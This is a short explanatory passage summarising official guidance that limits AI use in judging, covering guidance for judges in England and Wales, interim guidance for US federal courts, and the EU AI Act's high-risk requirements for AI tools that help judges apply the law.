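Official guidance is meant to keep AI out of the judge's decision itself. Under guidance issued in April 2025, judges in England and Wales may use AI for tasks such as summarising text, but the guidance does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Interim guidance issued for US federal courts in July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI and tells users to verify its output. In the EU, AI tools that help judges apply the law will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
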